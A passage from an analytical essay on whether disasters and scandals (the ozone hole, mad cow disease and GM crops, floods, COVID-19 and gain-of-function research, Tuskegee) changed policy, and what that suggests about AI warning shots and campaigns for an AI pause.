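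They needed to, because the first limits were much too weak. By the late 1980s the stratosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine. Antarctic ozone had shown no visible effect as chlorine tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion, then had collapsed once chlorine passed about two. Scientists realised that holding chlorine steady would make the hole permanent. Chlorine had to fall back to two parts per billion, and halving CFC production would not achieve that.

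The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London in 1990 that rich countries would stop making CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

The new science made these changes necessary, but Falkner argues that companies largely determined their pace. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on industry to tell them what was feasible. One drawback was that producers rushed to expand output of HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, even though scientists warned as early as 1988 that one of the most common HCFCs might soon be unacceptable. By the early 1990s, several European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs quickly, while the United States was more cautious. This was partly because the British producer ICI had committed to ozone-safe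 HFCs, whereas DuPont had invested in both. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut them too.

Policy lock-in would have been harmful if it had preserved the 1987 limits. Instead, the obligation to keep reviewing them lasted, along with the staff, experts and money to do it. Industry's interests also changed. Once companies had built factories for substitutes, they had good reason to want the ban on CFCs to continue, whereas coal owners oppose limits on carbon. This change depended on companies having substitutes to sell, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

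### The ozone layer today

World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The atmosphere is responding slowly because CFCs already released last a long time. In their 2022 assessment, the protocol's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The hole still opens every spring, and its size depends heavily on that year's weather. NASA and NOAA ranked the 2025 hole the fifth smallest since 1992.

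## Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep and Europe's rules on genetically modified crops

People most often credit mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep with turning Europe against genetically modified (GM) crops. Both events had almost nothing to do with crops, whereas the ozone hole was evidence about the chemicals that governments went on to ban.

Scientists make a GM crop by altering a plant's DNA in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Most of the early commercial varieties could survive a weedkiller or made their own insecticide. European activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, and the European Community adopted its first rules on releasing GM organisms in 1990, but most Europeans had hardly heard of the technology.

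### From beef to soybeans

Mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle, spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers fed them meal made from the remains of other cattle. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On March 20, 1996, the government admitted that the disease had probably reached humans, after ten people under 42 developed a new, fatal brain disease. AI Impacts dates this warning sign to 1995, when the disease first appeared in people, but the alarm began with the 1996 announcement.

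Two weeks later the European Union approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The first cargoes arrived that autumn, and Greenpeace activists met the ships. American exporters had mixed the new beans with ordinary ones, and food companies use soy in many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid the modified soy.

In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member governments. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned it. In February, scientists near Edinburgh presented Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Cloning an animal copies its genes, while genetically modifying a crop adds new ones, but both could strike people as tampering with nature. Critics already had a word that expressed that feeling, "Frankenfood", which an American professor had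 coined in 1992.

The next scare was about GM food. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weaker immune systems. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him within days, which looked to many people like a cover-up. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later found the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion.

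The British frozen-food chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large supermarkets and food manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999. The EU approved GM products in October 1998 and then approved no more for several years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

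### Did distrust spread from beef to crops?

The usual explanation is that mad cow disease destroyed trust in food regulators, who had wrongly said beef was safe, so few people believed them when they said the same about genetically modified soybeans.

Polls seem to support this. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found that between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Most other member countries also had double-digit increases.

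But the pollsters carried out the 1996 survey in October and November, more than half a year after the British announcement, so the starting figures already include any immediate effect of mad cow disease. The later rise could still be a delayed effect, but Dolly, Pusztai, the unlabelled soybeans and three years of campaigning could explain it too. Eurobarometer had also recorded falling optimism about biotechnology since 1991.

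Sales of GM tomato purée in Britain offer a more direct test of the theory. Two supermarket chains began selling the purée in February 1996, clearly labelled and priced below the ordinary kind. It sold well both before and after the announcement about beef, and sales collapsed only in late 1998, after the Pusztai broadcast. Britain had by far the most mad cow disease of any country, but distrust of regulators was evidently not enough to put shoppers off a cheap GM product that they were free to avoid.

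Comparing countries doesn't help the theory much either. Britain was not among the five governments that blocked approvals in 1999. Greece was, though it had not yet reported a single infected cow. This isn't decisive, because the beef scare was in the news everywhere and Greeks could reasonably wonder whether to trust their own officials. Still, if the disease had been the main cause, one would expect the strongest reaction where it did the most harm.

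Europeans were also selective in their distrust and remained much more favourable to genetic engineering in medicine, even though the scientists who made Dolly hoped to use animals to produce drugs. Patients could see what they might gain from a new medicine, but the first GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, so shoppers lost very little by refusing them.

Americans started eating the same soybeans at about the same time and mostly didn't object. The United States had no mad cow disease until 2003, and when George Gaskell and colleagues compared American and European surveys in 1999, they found that Americans trusted their regulators more. The spillover theory predicts this pattern, but the two places also differed in other ways. American agencies had decided by 1992 to treat most GM foods like any other food, while the EU's 1990 rules required special approval for anything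 made by genetic engineering. European campaigners could also start with the most sympathetic of fifteen national governments, while American campaigners had to persuade a single federal one.

A general European preference for caution explains less about Europe's rules on GM crops than people often suppose. American regulators were stricter than European ones about many hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and a 2013 comparison across many risks found no significant overall difference. Mad cow disease probably made Europeans more willing to believe the worst claims about GM food, and it gave campaigners an excellent argument. The evidence that it caused the halt in approvals is much weaker.

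### Campaigners, shops and sympathetic governments

Campaigners against genetically modified crops had been organising for a decade when the scares began. Consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations joined the environmentalists, and together they handed out leaflets, held lawful demonstrations and destroyed crops in the field. The protests were rarely large, but activists got plenty of coverage by occupying Monsanto offices in superhero costumes or undressing at a world food summit.

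Activists sometimes aimed to raise researchers' costs rather than attract news coverage. They often destroyed trial plots in secret, and guarding one British wheat trial added £180,000 to its cost. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but vandalism can't explain the whole drop, because the halt in approvals would have discouraged trials anyway.

Supermarkets were an easier target than governments. They could drop GM ingredients and lose almost nothing, because ordinary soy and maize were available, and they risked losing customers to rivals if they didn't. Their withdrawals also gave politicians evidence that voters cared. But most of the withdrawals came in 1999, two years after the first national bans, so they reinforced a change already under way.

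Those national bans mattered because approving a crop required broad agreement among EU governments, so a few determined countries could stop approvals for everyone. By 1998, Green parties had joined the governing coalitions in France and Germany. Companies facing a different rule in each country then had a reason to accept stricter EU-wide rules, if those would reopen the market.

### What the GM protests suggest about pausing AI

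In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, studied this campaign to see whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. He is less confident in his comparison with AI, on which he spent only about ten hours.

Harrison chose GM crops because they never had a clear warning shot like nuclear power's meltdowns. The protesters won even though no accident had shown that GM crops could do large-scale harm. He concludes that events with no logical connection to a technology can turn people against it if campaigners are ready to use them. So the trigger for AI might be something like mass layoffs, even if the campaigners' real worry is human extinction.

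Harrison was also encouraged by how strong the losing side, the biotechnology industry, had been. World sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. He thought AI companies were probably lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had, though he expected this might change quickly.

He advises campaigners to talk about injustice more than about probabilities of disaster, to ally with artists whose work AI companies have used, and to build organisations before the next trigger event. He advises against sabotaging chip production, partly because it would alienate sympathisers inside the AI companies.

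Harrison is not very optimistic about a pause in the short run. The GM protesters had allies in government, but he found no party in power that wanted to pause AI. Boycotts would also do less to AI companies, which were losing money in pursuit of much larger future profits and gave many of their products away. The GM restrictions had spread as EU member countries adopted stricter rules of their own, and the EU's AI law leaves them little room to do that.

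Some readers objected that the protesters had been wrong. Most plant scientists think Europe overregulated GM crops, so the protesters' success shows that protest can defeat a useful technology on poor evidence. Harrison agreed that Europe had gone too far, but said he was asking whether protest works, not whether its cause is good. That is a fair answer for a study of tactics, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes public alarm will produce sensible AI policy.

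Another critic thought the comparison would teach campaigners the wrong lesson, because governments see AI as vital to national competitiveness and never saw GM maize that way. The critic argued that officials need to understand the technical danger, as they did with CFCs, and that a movement that simply makes voters angry could lead to restrictions on harmless AI but not on dangerous AI. Harrison replied that the campaign against CFCs had also involved plenty of public pressure.

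Another difference is that Europeans could let GM crops in and change their minds later without losing much, whereas if the worst fears about advanced AI are right, people would have to refuse it before anyone used it.

In a companion piece, Harrison estimated that the protesters had raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. A reader noticed that his original method treated the halt as certain once the protests had taken place, which would exaggerate their effect. Harrison revised the definition, but the range is still his own judgement.

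### How a temporary halt became lasting law

The Commission had proposed revising the 1990 rules in February 1998, before the Pusztai affair and most of the supermarket withdrawals. The resulting directive was adopted in March 2001, five years after the announcement about mad cow disease. It limited approvals to ten years at a time and required companies to monitor their crops after selling them. Regulations in 2003 also required labels on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9% GM. These were roughly the conditions that the five blocking governments had set, and approvals resumed in May 2004.

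The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had halted approvals between 1999 and 2003, causing "undue delay". It also found that six countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval system was lawful in itself, so the EU could keep its rules despite losing the case.

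National bans were still hard to justify legally, because a government was supposed to have new scientific evidence of danger. In 2015 the EU let countries ban the growing of a GM crop for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use. Within months, seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory, and Britain and Belgium opted out for parts of theirs.

The EU has resumed approving GM crops, although AI Impacts writes that the halt in approvals "persists today". The EU had authorised 58 GM organisms for food and feed by April 2015, and it imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year, mostly for animals. One GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 that the EU approved in 1998, has stayed legal to grow throughout. Spanish farmers plant most of it. Czech farmers grew some from 2005, but according to iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou*, the paperwork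 put them off and the area has since fallen to zero.

In practice, Europe's rules still come close to a ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2018, EU farmers grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The best evidence of policy lock-in comes from the EU's treatment of gene editing with tools such as CRISPR, which scientists first described in 2012, after the EU had written its rules. These tools can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding anything from another species. The 2001 directive exempted older breeding methods that use radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, because they had a long record of safe use. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newer methods did not qualify for the exemption, so a plant with one deliberate change needed a full GM assessment even though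 a plant with many random mutations did not.

Public alarm seems to have faded by then. In 2010, two-thirds of Europeans told Eurobarometer that they worried about GM organisms in their food. In 2019, only 27% picked GM ingredients from a list of food concerns, though the questions were too different for an exact comparison. The law did not relax at all between the two surveys.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

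The EU took eight years to undo part of the court's ruling. The European Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament passed it on June 17, 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. The Commission says the law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules.

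The law divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. Once regulators verify a plant's category 1 status, they will treat it much like a conventional plant. According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), a plant falls into category 2 if it has more than 20 changes or tolerates herbicides. Category 2 plants still need a risk assessment and approval.

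The law still reflects several of the old concerns. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, that organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either category, and that countries can still ban the growing of category 2 crops. Food made from category 1 plants needs no label. The law is also far from a general reform. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, note that it gives gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms no route to market. In October, the campaign group GMWatch conceded in its *Review 606* that the industry had won on gene editing, but noted that it had failed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

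Greece helped lead the halt in 1999, but its governing party's members of the European Parliament voted for the new law, according to Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα* (2026). Slovakia is asking the Court of Justice to annul the law, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. German organic plant breeders have brought a separate case in the EU's General Court. Neither case automatically suspends the law.

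taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* reports that eight companies that sell GM-free products and four farming associations are also challenging the law in the General Court. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, argues that counting changes to a plant's DNA is unscientific because a small change can have a large effect. He also expects pollen from category 1 plants to spread until farms can no longer guarantee that their products are GM-free. These firms built their businesses on the old rules and would lose money if the distinction disappeared, so the policy, like the ban on CFCs, now has defenders whose support doesn't depend on the original alarm.

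### What the restrictions cost

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year because they could not grow suitable GM crops. That is a small share of European farms' total income. In 2022, Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated that if the EU had planted GM crops as widely as the United States, the world would have emitted about 33 million tonnes less greenhouse gas a year, equal to 7.5% of the EU's emissions from farming. Most of the reduction would have come from higher yields, which would have left less reason to clear land elsewhere.

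The accuracy of that second figure depends on its assumption about yields. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences reviewed decades of evidence and found no sign that GM crops had sped up yield growth in the United States. Other research, much of it from poorer countries with worse pest problems, has found large gains from insect-resistant varieties. Europe's rules may have harmed some of those countries more than they harmed Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, partly because its government feared losing exports to Europe, though it also doubted that the maize was safe.

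Some of the original arguments for the restrictions have held up badly. Activists in the 1990s warned of allergies, antibiotic resistance and long-term illness, but the National Academies found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than other foods. The plant biologist Detlef Weigel told Último Segundo that he sees no convincing scientific reason to treat a gene-edited plant like a classic GM one if its changes could have arisen naturally, but some scientists disagree with him.

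The remaining defence of Europe's rules rests on concerns other than food safety. Opponents of GM crops say that patented seeds give a few companies too much power over farmers, that modified genes can escape into other crops, and that people are entitled to know what they are eating. They have some support from the United States, where heavy use of weedkiller on crops that tolerate it has bred weeds that tolerate it too. These are stronger reasons for labels, limits on patents and rules about how farmers use particular crops than for refusing to approve GM crops as a class.

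## Events that changed little, and the danger of counting only successes

Writers on AI risk often cite Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and mad cow disease because important policies followed them. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often events change policy. Studying only such cases is a mistake that social scientists call "selection on the outcome."

Suppose 100 comparable accidents happen and 10 of them lead to lasting policy. The true success rate is 10%, but it would appear to be 100% to people who remember only those 10.

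Explaining why some accidents led to policy also requires studying the forgotten ones. Suppose 8 of the 10 remembered accidents made the front pages, and so did 72 of the 90 forgotten ones. In that case publicity made no difference, because one accident in ten led to policy with or without it. Someone who looked only at the remembered accidents could wrongly conclude that publicity turns accidents into policy. A full test also needs places that had no accident. If 10 in 100 of those adopted the same policy anyway, the accidents may have changed nothing.

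The list from AI Impacts is open to this objection, since only one of its twelve entries, on COVID-19, records no significant policy change.

### Counting the disasters first

A fairer method starts with a list of disasters, whether or not they changed policy. In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) used water records and damage figures to identify Switzerland's 13 major floods from 1848 to 2020. They found that only 3 had changed the basic aims of flood policy.

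Death tolls do not explain why only three of the 13 Swiss floods that Glaus and colleagues studied had much influence on policy. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people and hit nearly every canton, but led only to minor legal changes. The 1987 flood killed 8 people and affected 5 cantons, yet it led to a 1991 act that put land-use planning ahead of engineering. By the researchers' count, neither newspapers nor parliament paid the 1987 flood unusual attention. The three influential floods were the costliest of the 13, but Glaus and colleagues conclude that heavy damage was not enough unless organised groups already favoured change. Before the 1868 flood, for example, Swiss foresters had linked deforestation to flooding.

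Even three may be too many, because the researchers include the 2005 flood, and the shift towards coordinated risk management had already begun by 1997, when the country set up a national platform on natural hazards.

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared more countries over a shorter time. They asked whether worse disasters led 85 countries to improve their disaster policies more. Their data came from governments' reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan from 2005. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities in areas such as early warning.

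The researchers compared each country's average grade for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015. They tested whether the change was related to the number of disasters in 2007–2011, or to the deaths, people affected and economic losses they caused. They measured all of these against what was normal for that country.

The study found that 63 of the 85 countries improved their grades, but those with unusually bad disasters improved no more than the rest. The correlations between disaster severity and improvement were very weak and slightly negative, and allowing for income, starting grades and type of hazard made little difference. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their 30-year average. Chile's grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain of any country, while Japan's did not change.

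Japan's result also shows what the study can miss. Its losses included the 2011 tsunami, after which it switched off all its reactors, but the study's grades for disaster planning don't reflect that change in energy policy. Governments also graded themselves, without outside verification. The study covers only national policy over eight years, so it could easily miss local reforms and slow ones. Every country in it had some disasters, so it tests whether worse disasters have more effect, not whether having one matters at all.

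Later research mostly supports this. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) found that disasters had a limited effect on what cities did to prepare for future ones. Large economic losses prompted more action against the same kind of disaster, but mainly in countries that scored well on political stability and meritocracy. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 85-country study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

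Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) offer an explanation in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*. In their model, a disaster makes voters more worried about future disasters, but it also uses up money and effort that the government could have spent on preventing them. If the second effect is larger, the government does less prevention even though voters want more. Their evidence is still the comparison of countries hit by storms in 1990, which has poor data on climate laws, and they now call it an illustration rather than a test.

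Malawi is a counterexample. According to *Tracing the urbanisation of risk in Malawi*, the country's main disaster laws and policies each followed a flood or a cyclone. One bill already existed in draft in 2019 but was stuck in the approval process until Cyclone Freddy struck in early 2023. The government then amended and enacted it within weeks. The cyclone clearly sped up the law, although officials had written most of it years earlier.

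### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

COVID-19 is the main example of an enormous event that changed less than many people expected. It killed millions of people, and its origin is still unsettled. The virus may have escaped in an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, or it may have passed naturally from animals to people. If a laboratory accident did start the pandemic, it was by far the deadliest research accident in history, and one might have expected governments to restrict similar work quickly.

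The dispute is about gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Much of this work is harmless. The controversial experiments make dangerous viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to predict how they might evolve and help develop vaccines.

American rules on these experiments had already changed in response to much smaller events. Evans and Muldoon (2021) describe a 2011 policy that covered only influenza, followed by a series of laboratory safety scares in 2014. That year the government paused funding for some of the riskiest experiments until 2017. The scares killed nobody, yet the government did nothing as strong for years after COVID-19 appeared.

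In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that promised new restrictions within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that the government still seemed to be funding risky work. The policy came out on July 28, 2026, more than six years after the outbreak became public. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

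The policy bars federal support for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It also restricts some research abroad. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the previous rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research could lead to.

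AI Impacts' 2023 entry, which recorded no significant policy change, was fair at the time but is now out of date. It is harder to say whether COVID-19 caused the new policy. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that scientists had kept the debate among themselves until the pandemic. When Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, warned that gain-of-function research could start a pandemic by accident, but nobody had found decisive new evidence about the origin of COVID-19. The pandemic gave critics of the research a powerful argument, but the order also followed the 2024 election, which put some of those critics in charge.

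The policy may not last, because it is not a statute and a later president could withdraw it. It may not make people safer either. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts expect the limits to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology has given a similar warning, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

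Governments were also slow to act together. The Option Space reports that SARS, which countries contained within four months in 2003, led to stronger International Health Regulations in 2005, but the 2014 Ebola outbreak led to no new binding agreement. In December 2021, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They revised the health regulations again in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025.

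The agreement is the first binding global treaty on preparing for pandemics, but the United States has stayed out of it and the WHO has no direct power to enforce it. Negotiators also left open some questions about how countries should share pathogens.

The Option Space attributes part of the contrast with the quick treaties after Chernobyl to how clearly the source of each disaster was known. Everyone could trace the fallout to a Soviet reactor, while the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. Sharing medical supplies under the pandemic treaty was also a much bigger commitment for governments than promising to warn their neighbours.

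### Soares's argument about AI

In October 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the response to COVID-19 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Soares (2022) recalls telling effective altruists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Despite their efforts, he wrote, they had achieved "approximately nothing".

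Soares thought restricting virus research should have been much easier than restricting AI. Governments often pay for the research, so they could stop funding it. Few people gain from it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI companies stand to make enormous amounts of money, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments failed at the easier task, Soares saw little reason to expect them to manage the harder one after an AI disaster. He wrote that anyone who disagreed had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence by then.

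Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to the essay on LessWrong that COVID-19 was only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another reader pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread slowly, even though countries had much stronger reasons to want them than to want risky virus research. A defender of Soares answered that AI would require governments to perform better than they ever had, so past successes were not enough.

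Two other readers, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had mainly hoped that a warning shot would make AI companies more careful, with or without new laws. The pandemic is weak evidence of whether one would, because public institutions run many virus laboratories and AI companies have different incentives.

Events since 2022 have weakened Soares's example. The United States has restricted federal funding for gain-of-function research, so "approximately nothing" no longer describes what happened. But the restrictions fall far short of the global ban he was thinking of. They also took almost four years, much longer than the one year a reader suggested when asking Soares whether new limits would change his mind.

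Soares's test is also weaker if the virus came from animals. In that case, the pandemic was no evidence that laboratories are dangerous, and leaving them alone was not obviously foolish. Soares could reply that the pandemic still showed how much harm a new virus can do, whatever its source. Even so, neither one famous failure nor a list of famous successes can show how often governments succeed.

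### Why alarm fades

Soares was writing less than three years after the outbreak, when public interest was already falling. This fits the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*. In the first stage, experts know about a problem but most people don't. In the second, the public becomes alarmed but is confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. That confidence fades in the third stage as people realise what they would have to pay or give up. In the fourth they lose interest, and in the fifth the problem gets only occasional attention, though it may be no closer to a solution.

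Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course when most people suffer little from it, when its causes also benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. A distant industrial accident fits this description well, but COVID-19 fits less well because almost everyone suffered from it.

The 549-city study gives Downs some support. Cities took more action when their region had recently suffered a disaster, while older disasters had no effect. But reformers can sometimes wait as well. The American policy on virus research came long after the emergency had ended, because critics of the research kept pressing their case until their allies took office.

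Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the alarm usually outlive it. A short period of attention can therefore have lasting effects if someone uses it to build an institution.

### Tuskegee, Willowbrook and the ethics boards

American rules on medical research are a good example. In July 1972, a year after the Willowbrook scandal, the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had been running the Tuskegee syphilis study for forty years. The researchers never told the infected men that they had syphilis, and withheld treatment even after it became available, because they wanted to study the disease's effects on the body through autopsies.

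Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, two years after the Tuskegee story appeared. The act led to the institutional review boards that still operate. It also created a national commission, whose 1978 Belmont Report set out ethical principles for research on people.

It was easier to agree on a response to these scandals than to COVID-19. Nobody could seriously dispute what had happened at Tuskegee or who was responsible, since the government had run the study itself. Congress could also respond by extending an arrangement that many researchers already knew. NIH's hospital in Maryland had a review committee, and more research hospitals had set up similar ones after the 1964 scandal over cancer injections.

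The boards have probably lasted because they do not depend on public attention. Researchers with federal funding need a board's approval even if the public forgets Tuskegee, and universities that neglect the boards risk losing grants. The reform also did not close any field of research or threaten a large industry, so few people had a strong reason to fight it. Its drawbacks, such as slower trials, fall partly on future patients, who may never know they were affected.

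Control of funding can't fully explain the faster response to the Tuskegee case, because the government had the same power over much American virus research and took years to use it. A more likely reason is that the facts of the Tuskegee case were undisputed.

The United States might have set up ethics boards even without these scandals. In 1975 the World Medical Association added review by an independent committee to the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for research on people, and many countries that had no scandal like Tuskegee now require such reviews. The American scandals may have influenced those countries, but doctors in several places were already worried about research ethics, so the scandals may only have brought the American boards forward by a few years.

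## What the historical cases have in common, and where they differ

Most of the other policies, like the ethics boards, might have come a few years later anyway. The table below compares ten events. The relevance ratings come from AI Impacts, except the one for Deepwater Horizon, which isn't on its list but is as directly relevant to oil spills as the Exxon Valdez. Each response lag is the time between the event becoming public and the adoption of the measure in brackets.

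| Event | Harm done | Relevance to the risk | Response lag | Direction of policy | Duration | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee revelations, 1972 | Hundreds of men left untreated | High | 24 months (National Research Act) | Ethics review of research | Still in force | Review committees at some hospitals |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | 17 months (emergency-planning rule) | Safer operation, no ban | Still in force | Inspectors already at some plants |
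| Ozone hole, 1985 | Large seasonal ozone loss | High | 28 months (Montreal Protocol) | Cuts in CFCs, later a phase-out | Still in force, much stricter | Vienna Convention, conference planned for 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Dozens of direct deaths, many more cancers predicted | High | 5 months (two conventions) | Warning and help for other countries | Still in force | Voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
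| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Severe local pollution | High | 17 months (Oil Pollution Act) | Safer tankers | Still in force | Bills debated since the mid-1970s |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1996 | A fatal human disease | Low | 60 months (GM directive) | Stricter approval of GM crops | In force, partly relaxed from 2028 | The EU's 1990 rules |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | 49 months (GM directive) | As for mad cow disease | As for mad cow disease | The EU's 1990 rules |
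| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Eleven deaths, severe regional pollution | High | About 6 years (well-control rule) | Safer drilling | Loosened after 3 years | Existing powers over drilling |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Mass evacuation in Japan | High | Days (first German closures) | End of German nuclear power | Completed in 2023 | Germany's phase-out of 2000 |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Millions of deaths | Unclear | 79 months (US funding limits) | Less risky virus research | Too recent to tell | An earlier pause in funding |

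Most of these events are famous because policy followed them, so the table can't show how often that happens.

### How long governments took

The length of a response lag depends heavily on which policy response one counts. The two conventions came five months after Chernobyl, but Italians didn't vote on nuclear power until November 1987, more than eighteen months after the accident. The lag also depends on the starting point. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the paper on the ozone hole, but thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis.

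Rules can also take years to take effect after they are adopted. The historian Edward Balleisen of Duke University has studied regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. His *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) says regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because governments must work out what went wrong and then write and apply complicated rules. The Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months to pass, but no owner had to retire a single-hulled tanker until 1995.

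Countries agreed on the Chernobyl conventions quickly, partly because experts had already done much of the work. Four Nordic countries had signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1963 to help one another after radiation accidents. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a history published by the IAEA, European countries had also been signing agreements on notification and assistance since 1977. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA issued two sets of guidelines, one on mutual help and one on sharing information about radioactive releases that cross borders.

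These guidelines were voluntary. On May 21, 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, the IAEA's board decided to have binding versions drafted. Experts from 62 countries produced the drafts in five weeks, finishing in mid-August, and governments adopted both on September 26. The IAEA's published record of the talks reprints the old guidelines alongside the new drafts. Chernobyl mainly made governments willing to be bound by ideas their experts had already worked out.

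The conventions also took very little away from anyone. Lags were longer when a rule threatened an organised industry, such as oil shipping (17 months), chemicals (28 months) or GM seed (60 months after the mad cow announcement). But this pattern doesn't always hold. Germany shut seven reactors within days, at great cost to their owners, because the government already had a phase-out to return to.

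### Did the events cause the policies?

The amount of harm does not reliably predict the policy response. COVID-19 was by far the deadliest event in the table and has the longest lag, while Three Mile Island hurt nobody and led to a new rule about as quickly as the Exxon Valdez did. Germany closed its reactors after the accident at Fukushima, 9,000 kilometres away, while Ukraine, where Chernobyl happened, kept relying on nuclear power, which came to provide more than half its electricity. The Kennan Institute suggests that countries closer to Chernobyl have been less affected by its memory. Those countries may have had fewer alternatives to nuclear power, but that suggestion is still hard to reconcile with the idea that more harm leads to more restriction.

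Balleisen's list of what separates significant reform from cosmetic reform includes the severity of the harm, stalled reforms that the government had already invested in, a persuasive story about the crisis, repeated crises, and "proximity", meaning how much people think the event has implications for them. The cases here best support the point about stalled reforms. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and Germany had only recently dropped its nuclear phase-out when the Fukushima accident happened.

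Proximity in Balleisen's sense depends on how similar the technology and institutions are, as well as on distance. This may help explain why Fukushima alarmed Germans so much. They could blame Chernobyl on a bad Soviet design and a secretive government, but Japan was a rich democracy with a reputation for good engineering. However, the French could have made the same comparison, and they kept their reactors.

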